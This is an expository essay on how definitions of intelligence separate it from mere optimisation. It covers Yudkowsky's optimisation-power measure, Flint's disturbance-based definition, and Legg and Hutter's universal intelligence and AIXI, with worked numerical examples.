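# Definitions of intelligence and how they distinguish it from optimisation

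## What the question is and the terms it uses

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all study intelligence but have never agreed on a definition. Under many of the definitions they have proposed, a system is intelligent to the extent that it succeeds at something, such as reaching goals, adapting to its surroundings, or finding good solutions among many bad ones. But this describes optimisation in general, and many things optimise without being what most people would call intelligent.

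The eye has a lens that focuses light and an iris that adjusts to brightness. A person who invented such a device from scratch would be considered very clever, but nobody invented the eye. It evolved by natural selection, the process in which small differences between offspring and their parents spread over generations when they help their owners leave more offspring.

Prices raise the same puzzle. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) imagined that one of the world's sources of tin disappears, or that somebody finds a new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and more expensive, so people use less of it or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer too, and the effect spreads through the economy. Hardly any of these people know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to. Hayek remarked that a single mind might conceivably have reached the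 same solution if it had all the information spread among them.

Natural selection and prices both seem to solve problems. Either they are intelligent, which sounds odd, or "intelligent" means something more than "good at optimising", and we should be able to say what. Consciousness is a separate matter. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure how well amoebae and flatworms solve problems and make no claim about whether either has any experience.

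### Six terms

An optimisation process reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering of the many possible outcomes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and nearly every way of arranging that many atoms gives something that is not a car. Even if the rest of the car stays intact, most ways of reassembling the air conditioner's parts give an air conditioner that doesn't work. Yet the people who design and build Corollas repeatedly produce one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car. The outcome need not be the best possible, since some arrangements of the same atoms would make a faster or safer car. The definition also doesn't require a mind, and Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimisation process.

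The ordering may seem to be a weak point, because anyone can invent one after the fact, for example by saying that a cloud preferred to drift where it did. Yudkowsky recommends treating a process as optimising when it is easier to predict from its goals than from its inner workings. For someone playing a strong chess program, predicting that they will lose is much easier than predicting the moves. By contrast, predicting where the balls will end up after a billiard shot usually requires following every collision. The test is loose, however, because a marble in a bowl also passes it, since its resting place is much easier to predict than its path.

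A problem space is the set of states a system can be in, together with the moves between them, the start and the goal. In chess, the states are positions, the moves are the legal moves, the start is the opening position and the goal is any position that checkmates the opponent. The idea came from research on human problem-solving, but it can also be applied to non-humans. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply it to a slime-mould cell crawling towards a chemical signal, where a move is a burst of growth that pushes out part of the cell's edge.

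Blind search means trying options at random, with no information about which are better. Suppose a bicycle lock has three wheels of ten digits each, giving 1,000 settings. A thief who spins the wheels at random and keeps no record needs 1,000 tries on average. If a fault makes each wheel click at its correct digit, the thief can settle one wheel at a time and open the lock in at most 30 tries. The problem space is the same, but the thief now has information about it. Chis-Ciure and Levin use blind search as the zero point of their measure of how much effort an organism saves compared with random wandering under the same constraints.

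Natural selection is not blind search in this sense, although mutations arise at random. Shaking a box of atoms would be blind search, and it would never produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky explains that natural selection did produce rabbits because chance supplies the mutations but does not determine which of them last. Each generation starts from what survived the one before.

A domain is a class of situations that share the same rules, such as chess or dam-building. A beaver that dams a stream it has never seen before is still working within one domain. How finely to divide domains is partly a choice. For example, chess and draughts could count as two domains or as a single domain of board games. That choice affects how impressive it is to succeed in several domains.

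Abstraction is representing what many cases have in common and leaving out the rest. A child who has shifted a heavy stone with a branch may remember only the branch and the stone, or may grasp that a bar resting on a support multiplies a push on its longer arm, whatever the bar is made of. Transfer is using what was learned in one kind of situation to succeed in another, as when the same child later prises the lid off a paint tin with a screwdriver. The two often occur together, but an observer can see transfer in what a system does, and usually has to infer abstraction because it concerns how the system represents its experience.

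### Seventy definitions

The best-known list of definitions is *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. It groups about seventy definitions by source. Eighteen are collective definitions, mostly from dictionaries and encyclopedias, with a few from professional bodies and groups of experts. Thirty-five come from individual psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers.

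The Compact Oxford English Dictionary defines intelligence as "the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills". The psychologist Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Two other AI researchers, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, came closer still to optimisation by defining it as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks to observers like an immense search space.

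Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions in the list expressed one idea in different words. On their reading, the definitions repeatedly involve an agent that interacts with an environment, its success at some goal, and its ability to adapt when the goal or the environment changes. They took learning and understanding to be implied, because these capacities enable an agent to succeed widely. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and elsewhere turned this definition into a formal measure.

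This is partly true, but the groups emphasise different things. Some form of the word "learn" appears in twelve of the eighteen collective definitions and in only two of the eighteen from AI researchers. Nine of the AI researchers use the word "goal", but none of the collective definitions do. Several psychologists make new problems or situations central, while the AI researchers tend to require success across many environments. These requirements overlap but differ, since a system might handle many environments because its designers prepared it for each of them.

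The difference in vocabulary matters for the eye and the tin. Natural selection is a poor candidate for intelligence if the word means learning, reasoning and understanding, because those words describe things people do, but it is a serious candidate if intelligence means reaching goals and we treat reproductive success as a goal.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky criticised the first kind of definition, calling the dictionary and psychologist entries "mere black boxes containing human parts". Defining intelligence as the capacity to reason, judge and comprehend just lists more human abilities, which need explaining about as much as intelligence does. The criticism is fair to many of the entries, but not all. The World Book Encyclopedia defines intelligence as "the ability to adapt to the environment", which is not an especially human ability and is one a bacterium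 could have.

### Too broad and too narrow

Many readers see the bacterium as a reason to reject the World Book definition. Their complaint is the overbreadth objection, which says that a definition classifies systems as intelligent when most people would not. A critic making this objection points to a system that satisfies the proposed definition, expects everyone to agree that the system is not intelligent, and concludes that the definition has left something out. The marble in the bowl is a sufficient counterexample to any definition that requires only that a system reliably reach some final state.

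A defender of the definition can respond in several ways. One is to look more closely at the example and deny that it satisfies the definition. Another is to add a condition, as Yudkowsky does when he insists on taking into account the resources a process uses, because he does not want natural selection to look as intelligent as human engineers. The defender can also accept the example and say that the system is intelligent after all, perhaps only slightly. The most radical reply is to ask why common usage should settle the matter, which leads to the question of what makes a definition good.

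A definition can also be so narrow that only humans meet it. The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that this excludes cats and dogs, along with infants and people who cannot read the test. Boring admitted that the definition was narrow, but he accepted it because it gave researchers something exact to work with.

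Test scores do not settle whether a machine or other non-human system is intelligent. Test-makers calculate the scores from the results of human test-takers, so a machine's score only ranks it against humans. The link between puzzle-solving and wider ability also may not hold outside our species. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) therefore argue that beating the human average on such tests is not enough to show that a language model has general intelligence.

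Yudkowsky compares relying on IQ to building the first aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) credits the wider research on mental testing with many insights, but finds little in it about what, if anything, makes human intelligence special.

A definition of intelligence that avoids being too broad can easily become too narrow, and the reverse. Chis-Ciure and Levin, who want to apply the term to cells and tissues, concede that it loses its meaning if stretched too far. They also complain that criteria developed for brains and animal behaviour presuppose that brains set the standard. Both points seem right. Ruling out natural selection merely because it has no brain assumes the answer. But we learn little about natural selection or a marble from a definition that counts both as intelligent on the same grounds.

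### The test cases

Four systems are especially useful for testing definitions of intelligence. The oldest is evolution by natural selection, which tries out variants by producing actual organisms that then live or die. No part of the process contains a plan for an eye, yet it has produced organisms that swim, fly, build hives and play chess.

A market is different in that its parts are people, who do make plans. A manufacturer is clearly intelligent and may think hard about whether to replace tin with something else. But the puzzle is about the market as a whole, and no participant has to plan where the world's tin goes.

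Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of moves a second within a problem space that its programmers had laid out. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. They use Deep Blue as a prime example of a narrow system, one that outplays people at chess but cannot apply that ability to anything unrelated.

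The last case is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with an answer. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, so a person could write them all down with the best reply beside each. Anyone who followed the list would never lose, even without understanding the game. Somebody had to work out the replies, but the player only has to find the right row. A table for the whole of chess would be far too long to build, but if it existed, it could give the same reply as Deep Blue in every position without searching.

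## Intelligence as efficient optimisation

The main attraction of defining intelligence through optimisation is that we can recognise intelligence by its results, without knowing what produced them or whether it resembled us. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* gives the example of astronauts who find a machine drifting in space, whose cables are flexible superconductors far better than any we can make. The astronauts might have no idea what the machine was for, but they would still conclude that something very capable had produced it, because hardly any materials carry current so well.

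Other definitions make this harder. In the Turing test, a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares this to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help someone build an aeroplane. Testing a machine only on chess has a different fault, because the rules exclude shortcuts such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand. Outside games, people often admire that sort of shortcut as clever, and a good definition should give credit for it.

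There is also a practical argument. If a machine wiped out humanity, it would matter how well it could bring about the outcomes it was aiming for, not whether it was only mechanical and so not really intelligent.

Yudkowsky measures how well a system optimises by ranking the possible outcomes according to the system's preferences and counting those that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. He uses only the ranking because the numbers on a system's own scale of value are arbitrary. Multiplying them all by five leaves its preferences unchanged, so we can't use them to compare two systems with different goals.

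### Measuring optimisation power

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out Yudkowsky's calculation. We start by listing the possible outcomes and ranking them by the preferences of the system we are measuring. Next we count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, including that one. Dividing this by the total number of outcomes gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Finally we take the negative base-2 logarithm, which turns the fraction into bits. If *k* of *N* outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, then

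optimisation power = −log₂(*k*/*N*) bits.

The measure uses a logarithm because the fractions become extremely small. A trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also allow scores from unrelated problems to be added. A system that hits a one-in-four target in one problem (2 bits) and a one-in-eight target in an unrelated problem (3 bits) has hit a one-in-thirty-two target overall (5 bits).

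A stage has ten lamps, each either on or off, giving 1,024 combinations. The director ranks the combinations without ties, and the technician settles on the fourth best. Four combinations are at least that good, and 4/1,024 is 1/256, so the technician has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Choosing the second-best combination would have taken 9 bits, and choosing the best would have taken 10, the maximum for ten lamps.

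But a technician who flicked the switches at random would also hit on one of those four combinations, after about 256 tries on average. If it was the fourth best, the score would again be 8 bits, the same as for a technician who understood lighting and set the switches once, because the score measures only how good the result is and not how it was reached.

Bits of optimisation measure how surprising an outcome would be if nobody was optimising. An outcome that chance would match only once in 256 tries is some evidence that something was aiming at it. As one reader of the essay pointed out, how much evidence depends on what we expected of the optimiser. If any optimiser around would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

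Any sequence of 30 coin flips would count as 30 bits of optimisation if we could suppose afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that attributing goals to a process make it easier to predict. The supposed goal fails this test because describing it requires listing all 30 flips.

### Breadth and efficiency

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with optimisation power. The qualifications "efficient" and "cross-domain" each address a different problem.

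The requirement to work across domains excludes narrow systems like Deep Blue. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue to a bee, which builds hives but not dams, and to a beaver, which builds dams but not hives. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Yudkowsky adds that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. This would have taken much less optimisation than beating it at chess, but Deep Blue would have had no defence because its problem space contained only chess positions.

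No system can be completely general, because most conceivable worlds are too disorderly to contain anything it could learn or exploit. People do well in a fairly orderly world, and even here they are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. Yudkowsky still counts people as general because their abilities are much broader than those of bees, beavers or Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Blind search then scores poorly, and the technician who tried one combination scores higher than the one who tried 256. This reverses a common way of thinking about computers. He recalls a senior AI researcher who wanted to measure a machine's intelligence by its memory, its processing power and the amount of information its sensors take in. Yudkowsky counts these as resources used, so a machine that needs twice as much memory to do the same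 job is, if anything, less intelligent. Natural selection also scores badly, because it uses a lot of resources for the optimisation it achieves.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted this definition in a 2012 essay on whether machines could far surpass people. They noted that two agents may have the same optimisation power even though one seems to optimise more intelligently. For their purposes, they defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimisation of the world according to the agent's own preferences. One advantage they saw was that nobody could accuse them of measuring machines by a human-centred standard.

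### Steering and disturbance

Yudkowsky distinguishes steering from having a large effect by comparing an asteroid with a tiger. A large asteroid could do far more damage than a tiger, but with enough warning we could deflect it, perhaps with just a can of black paint, and it would not return to its old course. A tiger would follow you if you ran and wait at the bottom if you climbed a tree. We can test whether something steers by disturbing it and seeing whether it corrects for the disturbance.

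The tiger steers only within limits. Poisoned meat or an armoured tank will defeat it, because tigers did not evolve to deal with either. Most people would say that the tiger has some intelligence, the asteroid has none, and the hunter who thinks of poisoning the meat has more than the tiger. The comparison therefore supports the breadth requirement too.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. The wide set is the system's basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

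One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to bring its square closer to 2. If somebody overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program ends up with the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if its data were changed like this. Similarly, if someone knocks down a few walls of a house under construction, the builders put them up again and still finish the house.

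By contrast, if you nudge a billiard ball mid-shot, the balls come to rest somewhere else. If you push a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. Flint also considers a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside the bottle when they could have been in many other places. He credits Daniel Filan with the worry that some definitions would make the cap an optimiser. Flint's definition doesn't, because spilled water has no tendency to go back into the bottle.

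Flint's approach differs from Yudkowsky's in two main ways. Yudkowsky measures how improbable a result was, while Flint looks at how well a process recovers from disturbances. Flint also doesn't try to separate the optimiser from the thing it optimises. A tree grows towards its full size even after losing branches, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

A ball in a valley is a hard case for this definition because it meets every condition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and if you push it partway up again, it rolls back. Flint accepts this and calls the ball a weak optimising system. A fence across the slope would stop the ball, whereas a robot moving the ball to the bottom could lift it over. You could also give the robot a new destination by changing a few bits in its memory, but to redirect the ball you would have to reshape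 the valley.

These differences make it reasonable to call the robot a better optimiser than the ball, but they don't show that the ball is slightly intelligent. Flint mainly wants to define optimisation, and a continuous scale with balls at the bottom may be fine for that purpose. But Flint also describes optimising systems as a class of intelligent systems, which is hard to accept if the ball counts as an optimising system. Critics have suggested that intelligence also requires learning. An intelligent agent can succeed in many kinds of surroundings without knowing in advance which kind it will face, while a ball reaches the bottom only because somebody put it in a valley.

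Flint's definition also excludes some systems that people call intelligent. A program that identifies faces in photographs is, in Flint's terms, an AI system but not an optimising system, because it produces its answer in one pass and doesn't move anything towards a target. Recovering from disturbance therefore seems insufficient for intelligence and, if we count the face-recogniser as intelligent, also unnecessary.

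### How to count outcomes, and whose preferences to use

Whether the ball does any better on Yudkowsky's measure depends on what we assume would happen by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does not act. The score depends on how likely an outcome at least as good is under that distribution. Suppose the bottom of the valley takes up a thousandth of its area. If we treat every resting place as equally likely, the ball scores about 10 bits for reaching the bottom. If the default includes gravity, the ball would have reached the bottom anyway and scores zero.

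The second answer sounds more sensible, but the same reasoning would apply to any optimiser. If we knew enough about the technician's brain, we could say that the technician was always going to choose those lamps, and we would have to count zero bits instead of 8. The usual reply is that the default should describe what we would expect if no optimiser were present, so knowing the technician well makes no difference. This works for the technician, because we already agree that the technician is the optimiser, but it doesn't help with the ball, because we wanted to use the measure to decide whether the ball is one.

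Yudkowsky grants part of this, saying that we should talk about a system's goals only when we have no better description that avoids them. He adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to talk about human goals, because it could predict our brains like the moving parts of a machine. Whether something counts as an optimiser then depends partly on how much the observer knows.

The score also depends on the number of possible outcomes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a program must print a whole number, and smaller numbers are better. Printing 0 earns about 33 bits if there is room for ten digits and about 66 if there is room for twenty, though the task is equally trivial in both cases.

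A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed a sharper example. One program has to output ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Another program has to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this problem is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

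Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only because we spot the pattern immediately. A mind that could not see the pattern, and learned only whether each attempt passed or failed, would have more trouble finding one of those two sequences than finding a pleasant song. That is a fair answer for this kind of search, but a searcher often gets more feedback. Another comment noted that if the tester reported how close each attempt was, the first problem would again be far easier than the second. The searcher could fix one bit at a time, like the thief with the clicking lock.

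This exchange seems to show that optimisation power doesn't measure difficulty, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He treats it as a simple quantity from which we might build a more complicated notion of how impressive a solution is. But what we usually admire as intelligence is closer to that more complicated notion, for which he has no formula.

The choice of preferences matters just as much. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to say that somebody who is perfectly happy watching television at home has much optimisation power. Yet this person gets what they most want every evening, while somebody equally able who wants to end a war usually fails. A person who doesn't care what happens scores zero whatever they do, because every outcome is at least as good to them as every other.

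A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes is more impressive if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for this by measuring the value of each outcome from the worst one upwards. But adding a catastrophe to the list can then push any score towards zero, even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening. The post ends without a satisfactory measure. The research group Dovetail still describes finding a definition of optimisation as one of its core problems in *Defining optimization*.

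### What counts as a resource

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense, and recommended a production function instead, which economists use to describe how output on a task varies with each input. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving", and gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed.

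The ratio can be misleading when comparing problems of different difficulty. Blind search takes an average of 2 tries to hit a one-in-two target, which is worth 1 bit, and 256 tries to hit a one-in-256 target, which is worth 8 bits. The same method therefore looks sixteen times less efficient on the harder problem.

Yudkowsky's more modest fallback is to call one system more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This is surely right, other things being equal, but it can't rank two systems when one uses less time and the other less memory. Market prices would put time and memory on a common scale, but Yudkowsky objects that prices are themselves somebody's judgement of what things are worth. He adds that they would be useless for measuring how intelligent a whole economy is, since the economy set them.

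It is also unclear which resources to count. A foolish king gets more of what he wants than a clever peasant does, so the count should include his palace and servants. A commenter on *Optimization* guessed that he could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but might build only a litter on a desert island, even though his brain would be the same in both places. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as engineers, and said this was one reason he speaks of optimisation processes instead of optimisers.

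Past design effort may be the hardest resource to account for. Deep Blue had to search afresh in every game, but its programmers built it only once. Yudkowsky observes that people who understand such a program are impressed that someone wrote it and give no further credit for each win. Replying to a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power*, he pointed to a program that plays draughts provably perfectly. He argued that if we judged optimisation by how hard the search is, playing draughts would now seem to involve no more optimisation than water running downhill. Another reader objected that somebody still had to find the solution.

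The lookup table for noughts and crosses makes the problem worse. If we ignore the work of drawing it up, the table is an extremely efficient player, since finding a row is all it takes to produce a perfect reply. If we include that work, which seems fairer, then to be consistent we must also count the billions of years of evolution that produced human brains, and people no longer look efficient.

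Yudkowsky argues that the cleverness of humans doesn't make evolution efficient, any more than Deep Blue's victories made its programmers great chess players. So whatever makes a product shouldn't get credit for what the product does. He doesn't say whether the resources used to make a product should count against the product's own efficiency. As an alternative to division, he mentions measuring how much earlier design work it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. Design effort then becomes the quantity being measured instead of a resource used, and a lookup table that took great ingenuity to compile would score highly.

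### Putting efficiency into the goal

The definition may not need the word "efficient". One reply to Yudkowsky is that if speed or economy matters, it can be part of the goal, such as winning a chess game within two hours. A wasteful system that faces many different tasks, some of which reward economy, will then do badly. The definition therefore only has to require breadth, and doesn't have to divide performance by the resources used.

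A similar issue came up in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). One participant objected that exhaustive search, which tries every option in turn, would get the highest possible score if resources were unlimited. Another replied that the outcome already reflects the limits. A machine that is still searching when somebody smashes it after a year has achieved nothing and scores zero. The first participant pointed out that exhaustive search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The second accepted this because he thought the score belonged to a program together with its hardware and power supply, not to the program alone.

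This is a good reply for any task with a deadline or a budget. But if a goal has no time limit and there is no penalty for waiting, a system that searches for a million years could score as well as one that finds the answer in a second, although almost everyone would call the faster system more intelligent. To avoid this, whoever sets the test has to include tasks that reward economy and decide how many to include and how heavily to weight them, which is about as hard as deciding which resources to divide by.

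## Intelligence as success across many environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then turns this definition into a formula that includes every task a computer could simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight.

Legg and Hutter draw their informal definition from ten others, mostly by psychologists, such as W. F. Dearborn's "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems". Someone who profits must have a goal, and a problem can only be new to someone who didn't fully know the environment in advance. They conclude that intelligence must be the ability to handle a range of possible environments, rather than one known environment.

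This argument replaces novelty with breadth, which is reasonable if the range of environments is too wide for anyone to prepare for all of them. The definition also doesn't mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought, which 52 experts had listed in a joint statement on intelligence. Legg and Hutter treat these, like learning, as means to success, so their definition allows for useful capacities that humans lack.

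### Agent, environment and reward

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The formal version doesn't depend on how either of them works internally.

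One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, it may be better to guess none or two, and an intelligent agent should notice this after a number of rounds and change its guess.

The reward is there to communicate the goal. We can explain a task to a person but not to a dog, so we train dogs with treats. In one sense the dog always has the same goal, to get more treats, but the trainer can set it different tasks by choosing what earns one. Similarly, specifying an environment, including what it rewards, also specifies a goal.

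It is less obvious how to add up rewards over time. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer is behind by 36 to 90, but it catches up after 640. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle, but then somebody has to choose the factor. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there:

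V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where E stands for the expected value, or average over everything that might happen, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive cycles.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the weights

The formula covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. When test-takers have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58 for k = 5.

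They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because hardly any such sequence can be produced by a program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

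Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. A complex environment, with an elaborate structure that no agent could predict, would still be very easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values:

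Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ.

Suppose that there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits, and that three agents performed in them as follows.

| | 2-bit environment | 5-bit environment | 10-bit environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.00098 | |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.169 |
| Specialist in the 10-bit environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
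| Specialist in the 2-bit environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist scores much higher than the agent that specialises in the 10-bit environment, as we would hope. But it scores lower than the agent that specialises in the 2-bit environment and fails everywhere else, because success in the 2-bit environment counts 256 times as much as the same success in the 10-bit one. The measure therefore rewards doing well in simple environments as well as doing well in many, and the two can conflict.

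The conflict is unusually strong here because the 2-bit environment has about 89% of the total weight. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, whose weights add up to at most 1. If the total weight were more than about 0.42, an agent that scored 0.6 in every environment would beat one that earned a weighted total of 0.25 from a single environment. How often the broadly capable agent scores higher therefore depends on how the weight is spread.

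Legg and Hutter apply the formula to some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any pattern. A basic learner keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than the random agent in almost every environment. It also scores higher than Deep Blue overall, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess, and chess has little weight in the formula because its rules are complex.

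With a longer memory, the learner can succeed in an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions. If it also looks two steps ahead, it can handle a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger reward than resting.

This ordering agrees with common sense, but it is less clear where people belong in it. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether we would score much higher than some learning programs. Legg told Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, that he and Hutter were trying to define a broader concept of which human intelligence is one case.

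### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI has the highest possible score of any agent. Hutter constructs it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) by combining planning with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

In each cycle, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its experience so far, weighted by simplicity. For each possible action, it works out how those environments might respond, what it would do next, and so on as far ahead as it plans. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward and reweights the environments based on the response it receives. In the game with two coins, a long run of double heads would shift most of the weight to environments with biased coins, and AIXI would guess two.

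Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, show that an agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the environments according to their weights. AIXI maximises this expected reward, so it gets the top score. That score is not evidence that the measure is good, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI.

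Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out all shorter ones, including some that are still running, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, as usually defined, can't even be computed in the limit, meaning that no program could keep revising its answer until it eventually settled on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is detecting when two actions have exactly the same value, though choosing between them would then be easy. If we accept an agent that is only nearly optimal, and define value slightly differently, a program can eventually settle on that agent's choices, but we would never know when it had run for long enough.

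Hutter also describes a version that any computer could run in principle. It does at least as well, in a sense he defines, as any agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most time *t* per cycle. But its computing time grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*, which is about 10^30 times *t* for programs of only 100 bits.

Legg and Hutter don't think a definition has to be practical. They compare intelligence to randomness, which we can define as the absence of any pattern that would allow a shorter description. No test can check for every pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. But if we defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, we could estimate universal intelligence by testing an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments, without treating the sample as the definition. This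 comparison is a good reason to keep the definition separate from the test, though it doesn't show that the weights are right.

### Why breadth needs a bias towards order

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to rule out universal intelligence. They concern methods that search a finite set of options and never try the same option twice. All such methods, including picking untried options at random, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

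Suppose there are four closed boxes in a row, each either empty or holding a coin, with all 16 arrangements equally likely. You open one box and find a coin. Each of the others is still as likely to be full as empty, so you have no reason to prefer the box next to it. Trying the next box would be a good rule if coins tended to lie in neighbouring boxes, and a bad one if they tended to lie apart. Across all the arrangements, the rule finds a coin as often as it finds an empty box.

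Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't give every environment equal weight. Most of the weight goes to environments with short descriptions, which contain regularities, so an agent that looks for simple regularities can do better on average than one that acts at random. They allow that somebody might prove a more general theorem limiting all computable agents. They say this would suggest that their definition was too broad, but they knew of no such theorem.

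The reply works, but it means that broad ability depends on a bias towards orderly worlds. Hutter gives an example in which such a bias is useless. One action out of a large number *N* is always correct, the others are always wrong, and nothing indicates which is which. Any agent, including AIXI, can only try the actions one after another and, if it is unlucky, will make *N* − 1 mistakes.

Another of Hutter's examples has two environments and two possible first actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, 0 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped. The agent has no evidence before it chooses, so either choice would fail completely in one of the two environments. AIXI can therefore be the best agent on average without being the best in every environment, and the average depends on the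 weights given to the environments.

### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, because we can put a translator in front of the original program. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but the weights are powers of two, so a 10-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

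If another machine swapped the complexities of the 2-bit and 10-bit environments in the toy case, the two specialists would exchange scores, while the generalist would still get 0.169. This gives some support to Legg and Hutter, who acknowledged the problem from the start but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. An agent that does equally well everywhere isn't affected by how the weight is distributed among environments, but the heaven and hell example shows that no such agent can exist.

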